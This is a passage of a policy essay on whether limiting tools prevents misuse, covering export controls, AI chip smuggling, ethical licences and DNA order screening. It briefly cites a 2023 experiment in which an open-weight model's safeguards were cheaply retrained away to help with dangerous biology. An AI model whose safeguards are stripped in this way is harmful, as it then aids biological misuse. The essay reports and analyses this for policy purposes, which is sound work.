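The rule's targets had several ways round it. The controls didn't cover freely published software, so a criminal could still download a toolkit such as Metasploit. Spyware companies could work from countries that approved their sales. Israel, for example, isn't a member of the arrangement, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that several governments used against journalists. The controls had some effect in Europe. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, and in 2023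 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with supplying spyware to Turkey without a licence. Those cases suggest that the rule works best against companies based in countries willing to enforce it.

### "Good, not Evil"

Programmers can restrict their own software without a government by putting conditions in its licence. In 2002, Douglas Crockford, who popularised the data format JSON, added this sentence to the licence for his JSON software: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He later said that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption because they couldn't be sure what the company's customers would do. He gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil.

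There is no sign that the clause stopped anybody from doing harm. It did create work for people who meant no harm, because they couldn't tell what it prohibited. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, treated the licence as unacceptable, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation told its projects to stop using software released under it. In 2022 the main Java version of the JSON software moved to the public domain, which removed the clause.

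The Free Software Foundation opposes all such conditions. Its definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Richard Stallman, the foundation's founder, argues that developers should not control what other people do with their computers. He also thinks the conditions wouldn't work, because a government that tortures people will ignore a licence that forbids torture, and enforcing a licence depends on the state. And an operating system contains thousands of programs, so if every author banned something different, users could hardly keep track of what was allowed.

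In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a company that used his code, had a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. He took the code offline, which disrupted Chef's service. Chef restored a copy, as the licence allowed, but after several days of protest it said it wouldn't renew the contract. That same month Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. She and others in what became the "ethical source" movement reply to Stallman that letting everyone use a program for anything is also a moral choice, and that authors should be free to make a different one. They also point out that companies have lawyers and reputations, so a condition can influence them even if it wouldn't stop a dictator.

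IBM's request supports the last point, but it also shows the weakness of these licences, because most of the people who read them carefully aren't the ones to worry about. At Chef, public pressure achieved what the licence couldn't. Meta's experience with its open-weight AI model Llama was similar to Crockford's. The terms of use prohibited military applications, but Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and Chinese militaries used it. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for the American government. It made none for China, but it couldn't take back the copies China had.

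### AI chips

In October 2022 the US government returned to performance limits, this time for the chips that train and run AI models. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both calculated very fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A stricter rule in October 2023 covered those too, so Nvidia made a weaker chip called the H20.

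The government then tightened the limit in April 2025 by restricting the H20, but relented in July. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

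Smugglers didn't wait for permission. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount of computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (an H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made two separate estimates and combined them:

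- They added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the doubtful ones, and allowed for smuggling that nobody had detected. Their central guess was that a quarter of it had come to light. This gave about 530,000.
- They multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each probably sold. This gave about 700,000.

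The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

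The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how it became an approved Nvidia partner in November 2023, when it had no customers and very little money. Suppliers could ship it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was officially Singaporean. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia later located only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other companies reportedly kept supplying it.

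Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls. McGuire considers the most important question still unanswered, because Huang didn't say how many chips had reached China.

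Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting time on computers in other countries. This was generally legal until 19 November 2026. Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. Local businesses in those countries therefore have to apply even if they have nothing to do with China. Chip restrictions also led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge in 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell.

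Despite this evasion, the controls have probably made AI slower and more expensive to develop in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, out of some 20 million worldwide. Domestic substitutes are still scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price. Even so, Chinese open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best American ones. The controls do very little to stop criminals from misusing AI, since they can download those models.

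### Fissile material and chip-making machines

Controls on fissile material have held much longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Since the 1970s most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted international inspections of their nuclear material.

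Determined states have evaded the controls. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which tested its first bombs in 1998, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has obtained enough material for a bomb. The largest publicly known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium were of about three kilograms, well below the amount inspectors consider enough for one.

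The controls also place a fairly small burden on ordinary users. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb, and many research reactors that used highly enriched uranium have switched to low-enriched fuel. Encryption has no weaker form that would still serve ordinary users, because keys too weak to protect terrorists' messages would also fail to protect banks.

The machine that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips may be computing's closest equivalent to fissile material. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China since 2019. ASML sold only 44 of the machines in 2024. Each fills about 40 freight containers and needs the company's engineers to keep it running, so a buyer could hardly hide one.

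China has found a partial substitute. ASML could still sell it older machines that use a longer wavelength, and by 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was using them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. This is slower and wastes more chips. The Dutch government has since restricted the better models of those older machines, and McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of 2026 that would ban exports of the whole type, called immersion machines, to China. A team in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but it hadn't yet produced a working chip.

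### Why did some controls last?

| Restricted item | Can users copy it? | Who can supply it? | Do ordinary users need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Yes | Any competent programmer | Nearly all of them do |
| Fast computers | No, but they can link slower ones | Many manufacturers | More of them every year |
| Intrusion software | Yes | Many companies and volunteers | Security researchers do |
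| AI chips | No | Mainly Nvidia, but through many resellers | Many companies and universities do |
| Fissile material | No | A few states | Very few do |
| EUV machines | No | ASML | Only the most advanced chip factories do |

Whether a tool can be restricted seems to depend mostly on whether people can copy it. Once PGP was on computers abroad, the US government could not reduce the number of copies. The same is true of open-weight AI models once people have downloaded them, but Anthropic could limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because it kept the weights.

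Having a single supplier helps less than one might expect. Nvidia dominates its market almost as thoroughly as ASML does, but it sells millions of small, valuable chips to companies that can resell them. Inspectors can keep track of a few hundred enormous machines, but not every server in South-East Asia or every bag of fertiliser.

The number of honest users affects whether a government keeps a control in place. American officials relaxed the rules on encryption and fast computers after businesses had come to depend on the restricted versions. Those businesses could lobby, whereas few people lobby for access to plutonium. The influenza researchers who paused their H5N1 experiments and the scientists who warned against mirror life also had few people to persuade, though the H5N1 pause lasted only a year.

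## Can the problem be solved by limiting one tool?

Few people need plutonium, but nearly everyone depends on computers and fertiliser, and more than a billion people use AI. Critics argue that limiting general tools like these can't stop misuse. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

### Do misusers just switch tools?

The most common objection is that people can switch to another tool. If an AI company refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can download an open-weight model instead. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews several centuries of attempts to suppress technologies. He reports that none of the bans he looked at was completely effective, and that bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

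But people don't always switch to another tool, even when switching looks easy. In 1980 West Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was unlikely to have a helmet, so the police had a reason to stop him. By 1986 motorcycle thefts had fallen from about 150,000 a year to about 54,000, while car thefts had risen by only about 6,000. Most of those thieves were probably opportunists, but a terrorist group that has planned an attack for years would look harder for another way.

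How strong this objection is therefore depends on the tool and on who is misusing it. Restricting PGP did almost nothing to stop a careful terrorist, because anyone could get a copy. A restriction on enriched uranium is more effective, because someone who wants to build an atomic bomb without it needs plutonium, which is also very hard to get.

### Is the danger in the tool or in the knowledge?

A more basic objection is that limiting one tool targets the wrong thing. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that helpful and dangerous techniques are too closely related for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", a passage Nielsen quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Nielsen makes a similar argument about AI in his 2026 talk. He thinks the danger comes from a deep understanding of the world, so making one AI system safe won't remove it.

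He also expects the safeguards on any one system to fail, because armies and some companies will want versions without them. Removing safeguards can be cheap. He cites a 2023 experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open-weight language model much more helpful with dangerous biology by retraining it for a few hundred dollars.

Limiting a tool can help even when the knowledge behind it is public, because people usually have to make something with that knowledge before it hurts anyone. Amateurs have had plausible designs for an atomic bomb since the 1970s, but no fissile material. Public knowledge is a much stronger objection to limits when the tool is itself information, as a program or an AI model is. Even then, withholding the finished tool can slow down people who could use it but couldn't have built it from the published science.

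### Can a tool tell what its user wants?

A compiler translates a virus the same way it translates a spreadsheet program. An AI model can read what its users ask for, but it can't check whether their stated reasons are true. Most users are honest, so even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people. Suppose a tool has a million users and ten are criminals. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 honest people, who will make up more than 99.9% of everyone it flags.

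Banning everyone the filter flags would be unfair, but a seller could ask them who they are and what the product is for, as European sellers of explosives precursors have to. Sellers can also keep records that help the police after an attack, and this may deter people who expect to be caught. This objection therefore counts heavily against safeguards that only filter and much less against checks on customers, though someone who gives away a compiler has no customers to check.

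### Who pays, and who gains power?

Restricting a tool often harms honest users most. Sandberg's clearest example is the ban on recreational drugs. Decades of enforcement have drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while production and use remain widespread. He thinks this is typical, because researchers work openly and need funding, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law.

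The burden on legitimate users is a good reason to reject a restriction that stops few misusers, but it doesn't show that restrictions fail. The burden also varies a great deal. A biologist whose order arrives a day late loses much less than one who has to give up a line of research.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about the power such limits would give governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they point out that rivals can match the best AI models within months, so a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, and then public access to closed ones. Each new powerful technology would bring demands for the same restrictions, until the government had permanent control over what people may build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan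 ask supporters of such limits to say in advance where they would stop.

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples suggests that this escalation isn't inevitable. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for restrictions that bypass the normal process, such as emergency declarations, because that process exists to keep limits on liberty democratically accountable.

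### Matches and building codes

Nielsen proposes managing dangerous knowledge the way people manage fire. Builders use materials that burn slowly, inspectors enforce fire codes, and alarms and fire brigades help contain the fires that still start. Nobody relies on matches that can light only safe things. He cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He thinks trying to make one AI system safe is like trying to make a safe match, and that people should work on protections across society instead.

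He suggests that the same approach might work against disease. If biological disasters became common or severe enough, people could secure ordinary buildings against germs. He says that space in a high-containment laboratory costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property, a point he thinks Carl Shulman made first. The comparison suggests that cleaner indoor air is affordable.

The comparison with fire is helpful, but it leaves out that people also make the tools safer. The United States has required disposable lighters to be child-resistant since 1994, and young children have started far fewer fires with them. A child-resistant lighter doesn't stop an arsonist, but arson causes only a minority of fires. Most are accidents, in which nobody is looking for gaps in the building code, as a terrorist might.

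Fires also stay fairly small. They still kill more than 3,000 Americans each year, despite all that spending, but they don't disrupt the country as a whole. A defence against pandemics that failed as often would be much less acceptable, because a single outbreak can spread around the world.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument in different terms. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. They made resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk in their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In their 2026 essay, they defend that view against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on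 what companies release.

They mainly object that non-proliferation is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". A much cheaper way to train AI models could make it fail, and the damage would be worse if everyone had relied on it. By contrast, good backups make a hospital safer whichever model an attacker uses.

Several weak barriers can stop more attacks than one strong barrier. Suppose a single barrier stops 90% of attacks, while three weaker barriers each stop 60%, independently of one another. The single barrier lets through 10% of attacks, and the three together let through 6.4%. If the single barrier fails completely, nothing is stopped, but if one of the three fails, the other two still stop 84%. If all four are used and work independently, only 0.64% of attacks get through, so the calculation doesn't justify removing the strong barrier.

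Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time if done well. Their proposals for biology include better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, both of which restrict what people can buy. Much of their disagreement with Thompson is therefore about where to put the limits, and they would rather put them close to the harm than on a general tool.

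Kapoor and Narayanan's plan would be hard to carry out. Schools, small businesses and power companies would all need better security, and many agencies would have to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for being good at this. They suspect that restrictions on a few AI companies tempt politicians partly because a president can impose them alone. If resilience takes ten years to build and dangerous tools spread in one, the plan is a good long-term policy but leaves people without full protection for nine years.

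### What can a partial barrier do?

Nielsen criticizes relying on safeguards, but he also defends imperfect bans. Bostrom argued in 2002 that making a technological ban completely effective would be extremely hard. Nielsen replied in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar either, but he still benefits from having them. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power may have stopped or delayed some reactor designs without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop. This may or may not have been good for the world.

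A barrier that only delays misuse can still prevent some of it. Suppose a new tool creates a 1% chance of disaster each year until defences are ready, and the defences will take five years to build. If its maker releases it immediately, the chance of a disaster before the defences are ready is 4.9%. If the maker waits two years while other people work on the defences, the tool is dangerous for only three years and the chance falls to 3%. If nobody works on them during the delay, the tool is still dangerous for five years after its release and the chance is 4.9% again.

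This example assumes that the defenders know what to build, that they can build it without the tool, and that nobody else releases an equivalent in the meantime. In computer security, open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a company that holds back its model can't give defenders much time on its own.

A limit can be far more effective when it blocks a step that every version of a project needs. In the chain model, a project can't succeed more often than its hardest step does, however good its other tools are. That is why many people who doubt that anyone can control AI models are much more hopeful about controlling the supply of DNA.

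### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls this a critical chokepoint because an order shows both what someone wants and who wants it. A supplier can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous germs, check the customer, and refuse or report the order. An AI company has much less information for judging a question about biology.

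For decades American suppliers screened orders mostly by choice. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that investigators got several companies to send pieces of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months after its own deadline. The NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

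- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, report the ones it flags, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that the screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

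An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to require screening for all sales, and bills to do so were pending in both chambers in mid-November. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA,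 according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Screening policies are just as uneven in other countries. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes British guidance from October 2024 that applies to all suppliers and users, whoever funds them. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the world DNA synthesis market at 55% and describes the market as competitive and fragmented. DNA synthesis is therefore a weaker chokepoint than fissile material.

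Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want it to be hard to find out which ones don't. The second goal matters as much as the first, because a misuser who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks every time. If 80% of suppliers screen, a misuser who picks one at random has a 20% chance of avoiding them.

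Biologists who welcomed the American policy didn't expect it to be enough. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he wasn't sure the agency responsible would get the money it needed. Esvelt thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that biologists can alter germs without ordering DNA, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Screening is still a lighter restriction than a ban on biology software, because it leaves nearly all honest work alone.

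### Can people watch for danger without watching everyone?

Screening is a narrow kind of surveillance, and Nielsen observes that surveillance has often been important in making dangerous technology safer. Aviation, fire and nuclear safety all depend on noticing problems early. But he warns that surveillance gives those who conduct it power over everyone else. He calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism" if the only protection against abuse is that the authorities are trustworthy.

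He hopes better design can provide some of the protection. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to compare an order with a list of hazards without learning what the order is, according to its description on a Center for Health Security website. A drug company can then have its orders checked without revealing its research. But people still have to decide what belongs on the list and what the police should do when an order matches, and they could abuse that power.

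How much people have to reveal depends on what someone is watching for, and dangerous projects with fewer chokepoints take more intrusive surveillance to catch. Testing a city's sewage for new viruses gives early warning of an outbreak without identifying anyone. DNA suppliers learn a little about a small number of customers. The tags in Bostrom's imagined panopticon would record everything everyone does, because if a disaster needed only household materials, the police would have nothing narrower to watch.

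### Speeding up protection instead

If people can't stop dangerous technologies, they may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this "differential technological development" in 2002. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible.

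The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg observes that nothing required long sea voyages to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, European diseases might have killed far fewer people in the Americas. More recently, researchers began work on encryption that can resist quantum computers long before anyone had a quantum computer able to break older encryption.

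Speeding up a technology is also often easier than stopping one. Convergence Analysis suggests that people generally like new technology and funding, so they resist a new vaccine programme less than a ban. The unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage, because one far-sighted funder can pay for a protective tool that the others have overlooked. If five funders each independently have a 30% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 83% chance that at least one will support it.

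Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a defence-first version in a November 2023 essay called *My Techno-Optimism*. He named it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress in technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better air filtering and more secure software. Unlike Bostrom, he adds the condition that the best defences don't need a central authority to decide who the good people are. An air filter, unlike a global police force, meets this condition because it protects everyone in the room.

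Buterin would consider limiting one general tool to buy time, rather than relying entirely on defence. In January 2025 he wrote that if milder rules for AI proved too weak, he would favour having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Which technologies are defensive?

The policy requires somebody to judge which technologies protect people, and Nielsen shows how hard that can be. He gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree:

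| Technology | Why it might be defensive | Why it might be offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike | They deter other countries from attacking | They can destroy cities |
| A missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | A country that feels safe behind it may attack first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments might use them to influence people's thoughts |
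| Vaccines | They protect people from disease | An attacker could protect its own side and withhold them from others |
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the monsoon and cause food shortages |

Bostrom's own 2002 list raises the same problem. He included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. He also included superintelligent AI, which he thought could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he has come to think it at least plausible that such work will be essential.

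Some of the examples are more troubling than others. Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall, and he calls fire-resistant building materials a clear case. The missile shield is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the other side believes. Nielsen concludes that people should keep reassessing their judgements and seek independent opinions, which seems sensible but won't settle the difficult cases.

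Sandberg expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. But people can often classify a particular improvement to a programming language as offensive or defensive, even though they can't usefully classify the language itself. Memory safety helps a bank much more than it helps a ransomware gang, so a government that paid to rewrite old software in Rust would favour defence without having to decide whether programming is good or bad.

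### Are limits useless, or only insufficient?

Of the critics' arguments, only substitution can show that a limit is useless, and only when misusers can easily get something just as good. The limit on exporting strong encryption came close to being useless against determined users. A limit on information probably won't last, but even a temporary one can be worth having if people use the time it gives them. Someone who gets past a filter with an innocent-looking request may still leave a name and a delivery address. But even an effective limit can be a mistake if it burdens honest users too heavily or creates too great a danger of abuse.

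Defences are not always enough either. Nielsen calls a simple, cheap method that would let a small group cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". Some of these recipes might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technology people have. His extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible. He takes self-replicating machines that spread like a living thing more seriously. A building code would not help against a dominant recipe, and the only protection might be to stop the research that leads to it.

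Limiting one tool can solve a particular problem if the harm can't be done without that tool, but it can't solve the general problem. Most harmful projects can be carried out with any of several tools, and new tools keep appearing. Mirror bacteria may be a case where a limit would work, since nobody can release them until somebody has built one, and very few laboratories could try to do that.
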